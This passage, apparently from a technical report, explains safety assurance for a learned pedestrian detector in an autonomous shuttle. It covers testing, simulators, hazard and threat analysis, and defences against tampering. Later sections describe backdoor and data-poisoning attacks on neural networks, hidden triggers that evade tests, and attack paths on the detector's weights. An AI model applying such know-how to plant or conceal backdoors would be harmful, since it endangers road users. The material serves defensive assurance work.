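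Completeness is more difficult. The example varies six features, including four levels of rain and three degrees of damage to the sign, giving 1,728 combinations. One image of every class in every combination would require about 74,000 images, more than the whole collection contains. Some combinations cannot occur, but the collection still had too few images of heavy rain, so the engineers added synthetic images, using generative AI for the rain and glare. A detector that works on generated rain may still fail in real rain.

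The engineers then keep three sets of data apart. Developers train the network on one set and choose between candidate networks with another. A separate team holds the third, the verification data, until the developers consider the network ready. If the developers saw the verification images earlier, they could tune the network to them, and a good score would no longer show how well it handles new images.

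Verification data should be harder than ordinary driving. Hawkins adds images at the extremes of each feature and combinations that trouble human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. These images help find failures, but the miss rate on such a set is not the miss rate on the road, which depends on the shuttle's operational profile.

A component can be accepted with conditions. In Hawkins's example, the chosen network kept its mAP above 0.90 until artificial haze reached a level of 0.5. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report such limits to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who can then rule out driving in thicker fog, but someone must first establish how thick real fog is at a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins also wanted to show that the detector is no worse in fog than a competent human driver, but the published curve doesn't include human performance for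 comparison.

### What SMIRK's tests found

SMIRK exists only in a simulator. Its operational design domain is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. A network of about 7.5 million weights searches the camera image for a pedestrian, and an input check then rejects images unlike the training data.

Borg and colleagues generated their data with eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue, each walking 616 different paths. They used three figures for development and two for internal tests. The other three, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, appeared only in the verification data. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network ran the verification on 208,884 images.

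| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With input check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% in the specification, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, well inside the limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements, but for the five-image sequences it meets only the looser limit in their test table. Under the written specification, the component fails with its input check. It passes without the check, but then makes too many false detections.

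The input check also affected some people more than others. It added 2,762 missed images, and 92% of them showed the construction worker, whose appearance was new to the network. In a safety case for a real vehicle, this disparity would need investigation, even though the overall miss rate stayed within its limit.

The detector alone also found only 84% of pedestrians who were partly outside the image. This barely affected the overall figures, because only 1,031 of the verification images showed such pedestrians. The weakness still matters, since a person who steps into the road from the side first appears to the camera this way.

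The 208,884 images also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they show only three people and two geometric shapes in one landscape. As with the shuttle's 300 commuters, more images of the same figure add much less than images of new people.

The team also tested the whole braking system in the simulator. Six features of a scenario, such as the pedestrian's speed and starting point, gave 2,430 possible combinations. To avoid running them all, the team chose 25 that together include every pair of feature values. This selection can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine.

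SMIRK started braking at the first possible frame in all 25 scenarios, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had slowed by only 0.01 m/s when it hit them at 15.99 m/s. Both tests counted as passes because the requirement was to start braking. A detector can meet its specification when the car can no longer avoid the collision, so the vehicle's designers have to prevent such situations by other means, such as a lower speed.

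Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated scenes barely vary apart from moving clouds, and that they contain only what a script puts there. They also say that they did not systematically analyse how the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle, and that nobody should use SMIRK in one.

### A golf cart in two test environments

Bloomfield and colleagues tested the golf cart on laboratory rollers as part of a project called TIGARS, which also tested it in a simulator. The cart set its speed by combining the output of an image detector with distances from a stereo camera and a lidar. The tests took place early in the cart's development, partly to find out how well existing test methods suit learned components.

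The simulator, ViViD, sent artificial sensor data to the cart's software. It could not produce lidar data fast enough, so the team used only the 30 degrees straight ahead. Even on a powerful computer, the simulation fell about three seconds further behind real time every minute. The length of each processing cycle also varied between runs, so the same test could give different results.

The cause was timing, not randomness in the network. The cart's software compares the detector's output with lidar distances, and the simulator delivered the two with varying delays. The team tried to synchronise them to the slowest input, which only partly solved the problem.

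Unrepeatable tests are especially troublesome after an update. Suppose the shuttle's supplier sends new weights and the shuttle now stops half a metre further on in the simulator. If the old version's stopping point also varies by half a metre between runs, the engineers can't tell whether the update made any difference.

In the laboratory, the detector that labelled the printed car a "bed" also labelled a piece of test equipment a "fridge". It often gave "car" as another answer for the panel, with lower confidence. The team suggested printing the car on a road background or deleting "bed" from the list of possible answers. Either change would raise the score in the test room without showing how the detector performs on a road.

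Because the room was small, the team reduced the cart's speeds and distance thresholds in proportion. However, the system's response time did not decrease with them, and the cameras measured short distances less accurately than the longer distances the cart was designed for. A single braking command, even a false one, also brought the cart to a complete stop. The team proposed waiting for several braking commands in a row, which would reduce false stops. But on the shuttle, at ten frames a second, each extra frame adds 0.8 metres to the stopping distance.

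Three problems appeared only in the laboratory: the printed car was poorly detected, the cart could not resume driving after one braking command, and the lidar failed to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot. The simulator had exercised the control algorithm, but these problems came from bought-in equipment that behaved differently than the designers had assumed.

### When to believe a simulator

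Engineers have to show that a simulator's results are credible for each particular claim. They need to establish repeatability first, because comparisons between two software versions mean little without it. The shuttle's engineers can check repeatability by running the same version through the same scenario many times before they compare versions.

They also need evidence that the detector reacts to simulated scenes as it does to real ones. Realistic images are not enough to show this. Anyone can judge whether a simulated pedestrian looks realistic, but Borg and colleagues point out that judging a simulated radar echo takes a sensor expert. SMIRK used one echo for all pedestrians and another for all geometric shapes, and the team accepts that more elaborate echoes might have changed the results.

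Engineers can check a simulator by staging a few dozen scenes on a test track, rebuilding them in the simulator and comparing where the detector misses. If it misses objects beyond 25 metres at dusk both on the track and in the simulator, the engineers have some reason to trust the simulator for other dusk scenes, but little evidence about its accuracy in rain.

Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend justifying every change made for a test. The golf cart with reduced thresholds, for example, was strictly speaking a different vehicle from the one that would drive outside. They recommend stating what each kind of simulation is for and establishing confidence in the simulator's own software. If a test cannot be made repeatable, the safety case should include the resulting loss of confidence.

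### Searching for conditions nobody listed

All these tests start from scenarios that someone thought of. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any fault, also requires a search for scenarios that no one has thought of. Borg and colleagues, who worked from a draft of the standard, describe its process as a loop. Engineers identify triggering conditions, circumstances that expose a weakness in the function, such as low sun in the shuttle's camera. They test the vehicle in known hazardous scenarios and change the design if it fails. Then they look for unknown hazardous scenarios, add any they find to the known ones, and estimate how likely the vehicle is to encounter one they have not found.

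Engineers can search for failures in several ways. SMIRK's team repeated its scenarios, randomly changing every number by up to 10%. Borg and colleagues review work by other researchers who used evolutionary algorithms, which keep the scenarios that came closest to a collision and vary them further. Some of these researchers also used decision trees to map the regions where failures cluster. Engineers can also alter an image in a way that should not affect detection, such as adding light rain, and record a failure if the pedestrian disappears from the output. They don't need to label the new image, because the original output serves as the reference.

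Such searches find failures much faster than driving does, but they don't give a failure rate, because they deliberately concentrate on the conditions where failures are most likely. They also cover only the features someone has listed. SMIRK's catalogue contains no wheelchair user, so no search of it can reveal that the detector misses wheelchairs. The engineers need real driving, incident reports and people who know the route to extend the list.

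The search for triggering conditions has no natural end, but the engineers can set a rough stopping point by applying the formula for failure-free driving to discoveries instead of failures. After 1,000 hours on the route without finding a new triggering condition, they could claim with 95% confidence that new ones turn up less than once in about 330 hours. This claim needs the same assumptions as before, and it covers only conditions that somebody would notice.

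### The case for looking inside

An assessor might object that no amount of testing from the outside is enough, and that somebody has to understand what the network has learned. A single image from SMIRK's camera contains more than a million numbers, so even a large test set covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A detector may also give the right answers for the wrong reason, and then fail when that reason no longer applies.

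In SMIRK, for example, the simulated road was empty apart from pedestrians, so the detector could score well on them without learning much about people. Borg and colleagues had to add images of cylinders to the training data before the detector could tell pedestrians from simple shapes.

But the team found the weakness from outside, by showing the detector things that were not people. The objection is therefore at least as good a reason for more varied tests as for inspecting the network's internals. To be worthwhile, inspection has to provide something that such tests cannot, and the main candidates are mathematical proofs and explanations.

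A pointwise robustness proof extends a single test to its surroundings. Take a network f, a test image x and a distance η. The network is robust at x if

f(y) = f(x) for every image y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ η.

An ordinary test covers only the image x, while the proof covers every image within distance η of x, including ones that nobody will ever generate. The proof does not establish that f(x) is right. If the detector misses the pedestrian in x, the proof shows that it also misses them in every image within that distance.

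Bloomfield and colleagues doubted in 2020 that such proofs were of any use in a vehicle's safety case. One reason is that numerical distance is a poor measure of what people see. One image can look nearly identical to the original while another at the same distance looks plainly different, so no single η separates harmless changes from important ones. Another reason is that engineers cannot list all the images the vehicle will meet, and a proof around the test images does not extend to the rest. The attack these proofs guard against is also unlikely, since someone who wants to defeat a stop-sign detector can simply cover the sign.

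Bloomfield and colleagues were more hopeful about components with a precise specification. Researchers had used a tool called Reluplex to prove properties of a network that advises drones how to avoid collisions. That was possible because conventional software already did the same job and its required behaviour was written down. Bloomfield's group thought some vehicle planners might also have a precise specification, but not a pedestrian detector.

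Paterson and colleagues (2025) answer part of this criticism with DeepCert, a method that replaces abstract distance with a meaningful change, such as thickening haze. It can prove that the network will not misclassify any of the verification images at or below a given level of haze. An assessor can relate haze to the weather in the operational design domain, which is impossible with an arbitrary change to pixels.

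The proof still covers only the images in the verification set, and it assumes that the mathematical model of haze resembles real fog. DeepCert was designed for networks that label a whole image, so Paterson and colleagues would use a separate technique to prove that a detector does not lose an object. They acknowledge that many networks used in industry are still too large for proof methods of this kind. If the shuttle's detector is small enough, proofs might strengthen the evidence around a few important test images.

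Explanations can help engineers decide what to test. A saliency map, for example, marks the pixels that most influenced a particular output. If the map for a detected pedestrian highlights the kerb instead of the person, the engineers have a reason to test the detector on pedestrians in the middle of the road. The map describes only one image and does not measure how often the detector fails. SMIRK's networks provide no explanations, but Borg and colleagues still assembled the 34 kinds of evidence that AMLAS prescribes.

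The conventional code that feeds and runs the network is worth inspecting even if nobody can interpret the network's weights. Bloomfield and colleagues analysed the source code of the golf cart's image detector with a commercial tool and found changes that could make the code more robust without altering its function. An arithmetic overflow in such code can set part of the network's calculation to zero, with effects on the output that are hard to predict. The error might arise only with rare values, so testing with thousands of images could miss it, whereas code analysis could find it in an afternoon. The shuttle's manufacturer should therefore ask its supplier for this analysis.

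## Hazard analysis that counts attackers as causes

So far, the shuttle's engineers have searched for conditions that make the detector fail by chance. They also need to know which of those failures someone could cause on purpose, and how much effort it would take.

### What security-informed safety covers

BSI's code of practice *Connected automotive ecosystems* (PAS 11281, 2018) defines security-informed safety as considering the impact of security risks on safety. Security-informed safety covers deliberate interference that could injure someone, such as unplugging the shuttle's camera. If a corroded connector cuts off the camera instead, that is a functional safety problem. Copying passengers' card details from the ticket reader is a cybersecurity problem, but it injures nobody, and the code leaves out privacy and theft.

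The main argument for analysing accidents and attacks together is that they can have the same effect on the vehicle. In Green's *Can we trust the systems we now rely on?*, Luca Arnaboldi, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Birmingham, gives the example of a rock on the road. He can't calculate the probability that someone will put a rock there, but once it is there, the vehicle is in the same danger as if the rock had fallen. BSI observes that attacks usually change the likelihood of existing hazards rather than create new ones, and that they can make plausible a hazard safety engineers had dismissed as incredible. Engineers can therefore start from their existing list of hazards and add attacks as causes.

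Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) summarise the case in *Security-Informed Safety* as "If it's not secure, it's not safe". Taken literally, this is too strong, because a flaw in the shuttle's ticket reader affects safety only if an attacker can get from there to the braking system. The hazard analysis has to establish whether that is possible.

### How an attacker differs from a fault

An attacker can choose when a failure happens. Suppose the shuttle makes an emergency stop whenever its camera feed fails, and it spends 2% of its driving time crossing junctions. If the feed fails at random, about one stop in 50 leaves the shuttle in the middle of a junction. An attacker who can cut the feed at will can make every stop happen there.

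Attacks also have no stable frequency. Engineers can estimate how often a connector fails from years of records, but the number of attacks depends on who is interested and what tools they have. BSI suggests designing for a level of attacker, using a five-level scale from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. At level 4, a well-organised criminal group can spend several person-weeks on an attack and use every publicly available tool. At level 5, a hostile state can spend several person-years and recruit insiders. Engineers still won't know how often attackers of a chosen level will try, but they can estimate the risk from attacks up to that level and plan for recovery from anything stronger.

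Safeguards against random faults may fail against an attacker. Some safety microcontrollers run the same program on two processor cores and compare the results, so a random fault in one core shows up as a difference. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) reports that deliberately injected faults can defeat such chips, even ones with the highest automotive safety rating. BSI warns more generally that engineers can't assume safety barriers fail independently if an attacker can reach all of them.

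### A risk assessment in seven steps

The TIGARS project, which tested the golf cart, applied PAS 11281 to it as a case study. Bloomfield and colleagues set out the risk assessment in seven steps, which would look like this for the shuttle:

1. Establish the system's context and the scope of the assessment. The shuttle's boundary must include the depot and the supplier's update server, because an attacker could start from either.
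2. Configure the assessment. The team collects existing safety analyses, names the possible attackers and decides how to judge risk.
3. Analyse conflicts between safety and security policies. Mechanics may need quick access to the braking computer after a fault, while the security policy keeps it locked.
4. Carry out a preliminary risk analysis from the architecture, covering hazards, causes, vulnerabilities and existing safeguards.
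5. Work out specific attack scenarios, concentrating on those with the worst consequences.
6. Rank the scenarios by the capability they require and the harm they could do.
7. Finalise the assessment. The team checks how sensitive the result is to its assumptions about attackers, and adds controls where necessary.

Bloomfield's team applied only step 4 to the golf cart, so the project provides little evidence about how well the whole process works. Bloomfield was also one of the code's technical authors, so this was not an outside test. Still, the team expected industry to find the code challenging.

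The scope of BSI's revised edition, *Connected automotive ecosystems* (April 2026), assigns security staff to identify threats and vulnerabilities, and safety staff to assess consequences and manage the safety risk, although either group may find something the other missed. It also counts computer vision that reads road signs as communication with the outside world, so a team following the new edition has to examine what reaches the camera as well as what arrives by radio.

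### The camera feed, one guideword at a time

For step 4, Bloomfield and colleagues used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team takes each connection in the system diagram and applies guidewords, such as "no" or "late", to the data flowing through it. For each guideword, the team works out how the data would deviate, what could cause this, what harm could follow and what would prevent it. The golf cart team included malicious acts among the possible causes. They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge of the vehicle, since anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise attacking it.

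One published row covers the connection from the camera to the object detector. The guideword is "no action", and the deviation is that no image arrives. The accidental cause is a hardware failure, the malicious cause is tampering with the lens, and the resulting hazard is a needless emergency stop. The row lists two safeguards, a cross-check against the lidar and checks before each test. The team recommended adding diagnostics for a lost feed and for poor image quality.

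The shuttle has no lidar for a cross-check. Its own study of the same connection might include these rows:

| Guideword | Deviation | Accidental cause | Malicious cause | Consequence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No image arrives | Broken cable | Someone unplugs the camera | Needless stop, perhaps in a junction | Alarm for a lost feed |
| Late | Images arrive half a second late | Overloaded computer | Malware floods the vehicle's network | Shuttle travels 4.2 metres further before braking | Time limit on each image |
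| Repeated | Old images arrive as new ones | Memory fault | Attacker replays an empty street | Shuttle hits a pedestrian | Image counter |
| Wrong | Image is dark or blurred | Dirt on the lens | Tape on the lens | Shuttle hits a pedestrian | Image-quality check |

The team has to check each control against both causes. An image counter catches the memory fault because the same number keeps arriving, but it misses an attacker who can write new numbers on old images. The image-quality check misses this attack too, because the replayed images are sharp. Tape on the lens would not trigger the lost-feed alarm, because the camera still sends a picture, although a black one. This is a good reason to use two separate diagnostics, as the golf cart team recommends.

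The emergency stop is also a control that an attacker can exploit to cause harm. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that stopping in the middle of a junction could be hazardous. An alarm for a lost feed will detect the unplugged camera, but the shuttle also needs a safer response than stopping wherever it is.

A HAZOP covers only the connections on the diagram. The detector's weights come from the supplier's server, so a team that studied only the vehicle's live data flows would miss an attack on the weights. The shuttle's engineers should add the route from that server to the diagram and apply the same guidewords to it.

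### Rating an attack on the detector's weights

ISO/SAE 21434, the automotive cybersecurity standard, has its own method, called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). TARA covers financial, operational and privacy damage as well as safety, so only part of its output belongs in a safety case.

The analysis begins with an asset, something worth protecting. Here, the asset is the detector's weights, and the property to protect is their integrity. A damage scenario describes the harm: here, the shuttle does not brake for a pedestrian. Analysts rate its impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe. This one is severe because a collision at 30 km/h can kill.

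A threat scenario describes how someone could compromise the asset, for example by replacing the weights with a version that ignores pedestrians. An attack path lists the steps involved. Suppose a dishonest mechanic has the shuttle in the workshop for a day. The mechanic uses a well-timed electromagnetic pulse to make the control unit skip its check that files come from the supplier, then loads the replacement weights.

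One method in the standard rates how feasible the path is by adding up points for five kinds of difficulty. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table uses Breier and Hou's reference points for this kind of pulse attack and for a workshop's access to a vehicle.

| Difficulty | First person to develop the attack | Someone repeating a published attack |
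|---|---|---|
| Time | up to six months: 17 | up to a week: 1 |
| Skill | expert: 6 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the component | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | moderate: 4 | moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | specialised: 4 | specialised: 4 |
| Total | 31, very low feasibility | 15, medium feasibility |

Analysts then combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes the standard's example scheme, in which severe impact and high feasibility give a value of 5. The value falls as either decreases. If impact stays severe, medium feasibility gives 4 and very low feasibility gives 2. The manufacturer might accept a risk of 2, but would probably have to reduce a risk of 4.

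A threat scenario normally takes the rating of its easiest attack path. Breier and Hou give 7 points to reading a control unit's memory through an open debug port in a workshop. If the shuttle's port is open and writing to memory is as easy as reading it, the mechanic doesn't need the pulse, and the risk value is 5. The manufacturer should close the port before paying for electromagnetic pulse tests on the unit. In seven of the ten published attacks on automotive components that Breier and Hou reviewed, the attackers used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism. Only four studies included an attack on the cryptographic calculation itself.

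### What a feasibility rating assumes

The feasibility rating of the mechanic's attack rose from very low to medium without any change to the shuttle. Most of the difference comes from the scoring of attack time, which assigns 4 points for up to a month and 17 for up to six months. An analyst who expects the attack to take five weeks instead of four adds 13 points, nearly the full width of the "high" band.

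The feasibility rating also depends on the assumed attacker. If a stranger had to remove the control unit and put it back unnoticed, the published attack would score 21, which means low feasibility. If the attacker had a spare unit in a laboratory and no time limit, it would score 11, which means high feasibility. Breier and Hou also cite industry criticism that ratings are inconsistent, partly because analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently.

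The standard's simpler methods avoid this disagreement, but they ignore the component's actual resistance. One rates every attack that needs physical access as very low. Another multiplies four scores from a common vulnerability scale:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V depends on how the attacker reaches the component, C on the attack's complexity, P on the privileges needed and U on whether a user must take part. For physical access, V is 0.20, and the product of the other three is at most 0.556, so E cannot exceed 0.91. Any value up to 1.05 counts as very low, so an open debug port and a well-protected chip get the same rating.

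Analysts who study learned components have to make similar guesses. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, combined hazard analysis with threat analysis for a camera-based perception system. They judged that manipulated images are easy to inject into the training data, so they rated this attack as highly feasible. They acknowledge that their ratings rest on their own judgement rather than on incident data or a panel of experts. How easily an attacker could do this to the shuttle's detector depends on who can add images to the supplier's collection.

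Breier and Hou propose rating every hardware attack as if someone had already published it, unless evidence shows that attacking each new unit would take as much work as attacking the first. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which gives attackers time to publish. The manufacturer gets no credit for the component's resistance until it has the necessary evidence. For the shuttle's update check, that evidence is a test on production-representative hardware, because the possible harm is severe and other protections depend on the check.

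This is a sensible default, but it makes the ratings less useful for setting priorities. For an attacker with a spare unit and unlimited time, all four hardware attacks that Breier and Hou rate come out as highly feasible, so only tests of the actual component could separate strong designs from weak ones.

### How quickly the ratings age

A rating can become outdated as soon as someone publishes an attack. In 2024, a team at the Pwn2Own hacking contest compromised a Tesla control unit in under 30 seconds, according to Green. Contestants prepare their attacks in advance, so the 30 seconds excludes the time spent developing them. A rating based on months of development would offer little assurance once others had the method.

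AI could shorten the development itself. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 post by the UK's AI Security Institute, measures how long a human expert would need for the cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

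A week's work and six months' work differ by 16 points on the feasibility scale. Six months is 26 times as long as a week, or about 4.7 doublings. If the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, they would go from week-long tasks to six-month tasks in about 22 months. If it doubles every 8 months, that would take a little over three years, which is still short compared with a vehicle's service life.

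Help from AI models would affect remote attacks most. Suppose an expert would need six months to break into the server that distributes the shuttle's weights. That gives 17 points for time, 6 for skill and 3 for restricted knowledge of the server. Internet access and ordinary computers add no points, so the total is 26 and feasibility is very low. If an AI model reduces the work to a week and the required skill to "proficient", the total falls to 7 and feasibility becomes high. With severe impact, the risk value rises from 2 to 5. The mechanic's attack would get easier too, but the mechanic would still need the shuttle and the pulse equipment.

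The automotive evidence is consistent with a focus on remote attacks, but it doesn't show that AI is responsible. Green reports that cyberattacks on automotive and smart-mobility organisations more than doubled in 2025, and that 92% of them were remote. Those figures count attacks on organisations, so the shuttle's manufacturer can't use them to estimate how often anyone tries to interfere with a vehicle's brakes.

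The AISI results also don't translate directly into feasibility points. The tasks test skills such as reverse engineering and exploiting websites in self-contained setups, not attacks on vehicles. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, so no task is close to the length of a six-month project. Human experts timed just over a third of the tasks, and the other durations are estimates. AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction.

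In separate tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, but the network had no active defences and the model started with access to it. The main suite's results understate what the models can do because AISI limited the computing effort for each task. Not every attacker can use the strongest models, and defenders can use them to find flaws first, although a manufacturer still has to get each repair into every vehicle.

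The evidence is too weak to justify a schedule for lowering feasibility ratings, but it is a good reason to record what each rating depends on. On the standard's example scale, window of opportunity and equipment together contribute at most 19 points, which is still medium feasibility. Every rating of low or very low therefore relies partly on the attacker lacking time, skill or inside knowledge. AI could help an attacker who lacks time or skill, and one who buys a spare control unit may be able to get the inside knowledge from it.

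The shuttle's manufacturer should therefore date each rating and note which points come from time and skill. Breier and Hou would reopen a rating when someone publishes an attack on the same family of components, and BSI gives the release of a new attack tool as a reason to update the risk estimate. An AI model that can do in an afternoon what the analysts expected to take months is an equally good reason to revise the rating.

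## Security barriers that keep the tested model and its data unaltered

The integrity premise requires that the detector running in the shuttle is the one the assessor tested, and that nobody has tampered with the data used to train and test it. Ordinary security technology is good at establishing the first condition, but the second is much harder to establish because someone may tamper with the data before there is a finished detector to protect.

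Each security barrier supports one narrow claim, and a safety case should rely on that claim instead of a broad one such as "the detector is secure".

| Step | Possible tampering | Barrier | Claim the barrier supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Someone adds, removes or relabels images | Provenance records and hashes | These are the images the named sources supplied |
| Training | Someone alters the training program or the weights | Access control and logs | Only the named people could change this training run |
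| Testing | Someone swaps test images or edits results | Separately held test set, signed test report | These weights gave these results on these images |
| Signing | Someone obtains a signature for untested weights | Protected key, approval by two people | Two authorised people released this file |
| Delivery | Someone replaces the file on the update server | Digital signature | This file is exactly the one that was signed |
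| Loading | Someone writes other weights into the shuttle's memory | Secure boot | The shuttle started with signed software |
| Execution | Someone forges or changes messages to the brakes | Network separation, message authentication | This message came unchanged from a unit that holds the key |

### Keeping track of the training data

A provenance record lists where each image came from, who labelled it and what anyone has changed since. To detect later changes, engineers compute a cryptographic hash of each batch, a short number calculated from the contents of the files. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash for a batch of any size. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. If the supplier keeps the hashes where the people handling the images can't edit them, it can check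 later that the training run used the batch it accepted.

The hash can't detect tampering that happened before the batch arrived. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes data poisoning, in which an attacker adds, deletes or alters training samples, possibly while vehicles are still collecting them. The attacker tries to keep the altered data statistically close enough to the original to pass validation.

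Spot checks help only if the attacker needs many images. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the American intelligence agency IARPA, cites one attack that worked with 1% of the training data and others that worked with as little as 0.005%. In a collection of 52,000 images, the size of Hawkins's stop-sign collection, those fractions are 520 images and about three. A reviewer who examines 500 random images has a 99% chance of picking at least one of the 520, but only a 3% chance of picking any of the three. The attacks targeted other kinds of model, so the fractions are only a rough guide for a detector.

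The reviewer may also inspect a poisoned image and see nothing wrong. Reese and colleagues describe attacks in which no single training example looks suspicious, and others that leave the images unchanged and falsify only some of the labels.

Provenance records are worth keeping because, if a labelling contractor turns out to be dishonest, the supplier can use them to find every image the contractor handled and every version of the detector trained on those images.

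### Why a poisoned detector passes its tests

Paul Wooderson of the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, writing in The Engineer, gives an example of crude data poisoning: swapping images of red and green traffic lights in the training data. He says vehicle tests would soon reveal the swap, but more subtle changes could be harder to spot.

The difficult case is a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor or Trojan. The network learns from poisoned data to link a feature with a wrong output, and behaves normally when the feature is absent. In BadNets, the first such attack on an image classifier, a traffic-sign network performed well on test data but mislabelled a stop sign that carried a simple visual trigger. According to Reese and colleagues, the work also showed that such backdoors can survive retraining for a new task.

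Ordinary tests miss the trigger because it almost never appears in them, which is also why the shuttle's 30,000 clean demands missed the printed pattern. If a trigger turns up in one ordinary image in 10 million, the chance that SMIRK's 208,884 verification images include it is about 2%. Even then, the engineers would see one extra miss among the many that the requirement allows. A larger test set helps little, because the attacker can choose a rarer trigger.

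Theory suggests that better testing from the outside may not reveal tampering. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that a tester without the secret key cannot feasibly find any input on which the original and altered versions differ. The proof assumes that digital signatures, which also protect software updates, are secure. For two simple training methods, they also constructed backdoors that stay hidden even from a buyer who has the weights and the training data.

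It is less clear how far this applies to a vehicle. The second result doesn't cover a deep network like the shuttle's detector. The first does in principle, but its trigger is a small, exact change to the input data. In Goldwasser's example, a loan applicant alters the last digits of the amount requested. A person standing in the street can't set the last digits of a camera's pixel values, so this kind of trigger, unlike a visible one of the BadNets kind, would probably require access to the digital camera feed inside the shuttle.

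### Looking for triggers in the finished weights

IARPA's programme was meant for organisations that receive a finished model but cannot see how it was trained. Its research teams built detectors that examined a model's files and estimated whether it contained a trigger. The organisers tested the detectors on withheld collections of clean and poisoned models.

Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the analyst has reference models, but its performance falls sharply on large ones. Trigger inversion, the second approach, works backwards from a wrong output to the input feature that produces it. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests.

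A laboratory may find a trigger but be unable to describe it. In a 2024 competition, entrants tried to reconstruct triggers that the organisers had planted in an image classifier, and survey participants chose what each reconstruction showed from eight options. For the IARPA programme's entry, 92% recognised a clownfish patch but only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. The shuttle's manufacturer would struggle to watch the route for a trigger that nobody can describe.

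Unreliable triggers may be harder to find, and they could still cause an injury on a busy route. In a test on language models, the four best detectors separated clean from poisoned models perfectly when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. With less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst did little better than chance. However, only 12 models were involved, and most detectors lost little accuracy in an earlier test on question-answering models.

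The search can also find what the programme calls natural Trojans, shortcuts that a network learned from its data without any attacker, such as associating cows with grass. These make sabotage harder to distinguish from bad training, but the distinction matters little to the shuttle's assessor, because a detector that misses pedestrians whenever they carry a yellow bag is unsafe in either case.

Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a trigger an unsolved problem, because the repaired model may keep some of the weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues report that some of their backdoors survive when a buyer trains the network a little further. Adding random noise to each image can neutralise a trigger if the buyer knows how large the trigger can be, but enough noise may also ruin the detector's accuracy on clean images. The safer course for the shuttle is to reject the weights and have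 the detector trained again on data with a better record.

### When the buyer cannot inspect the weights

The shuttle's manufacturer has less access than the buyers IARPA had in mind, because its supplier keeps the weights secret. The most useful arrangement the manufacturer can negotiate is to have an independent laboratory examine the weights on the supplier's premises, under a confidentiality agreement, so that the manufacturer learns the result without seeing the weights.

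If the manufacturer records test images on the route and keeps them from the supplier, the supplier can't alter them. Good results on these images support the claim that the detector works on ordinary scenes. They provide almost no evidence about whether it has a secret trigger, although testers can slightly improve their chances of finding one by dressing pedestrians in unusual clothes and adding stickers, bags and signs to the scene.

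The manufacturer could also run a second supplier's detector on the same recordings and examine every image on which the two disagree. This comparison is weaker if both suppliers started from the same public dataset or pre-trained network, because both detectors may then respond to the same trigger. To check for this, the manufacturer needs a list of the datasets and pre-trained networks used to build each detector.

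*AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, a slide presentation by Wallace Ruiz of the testing company DEKRA, recommends such a bill of materials for AI models, together with supplier verification and traceability. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues for the EU's cybersecurity agency and research centre, had raised the same problem. It observed that third-party pre-trained models had become part of the automotive supply chain, and asked for checks on data and models throughout their life instead of once during development.

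A supplier audit should establish who can add images, who can change the training program, and whether one person can do both unobserved. If few people have this access and nobody can do both unobserved, fewer people could have poisoned the detector and anyone who did is more likely to have left traces, but the audit still can't rule out poisoning.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger option, a mathematical proof that the supplier ran an agreed training procedure correctly. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those alone is enough to plant some of their backdoors. Producing it takes considerably more work than the training. It suits a buyer who only rents computing power, but the shuttle's manufacturer is paying for the supplier's expertise and has no agreed procedure to check against.

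### What a signature proves

Once the detector has passed its tests, the supplier computes the hash of its file and combines it with a private key to produce a digital signature. The shuttle holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. When the shuttle receives the file, it computes the file's hash, uses the public key to check the signature against that hash, and accepts the file only if the check succeeds.

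SMIRK's detector has 7.5 million weights, which take up about 30 megabytes at four bytes each. Changing even one weight on the update server changes the file's hash, and an attacker can't sign the new hash without the private key.

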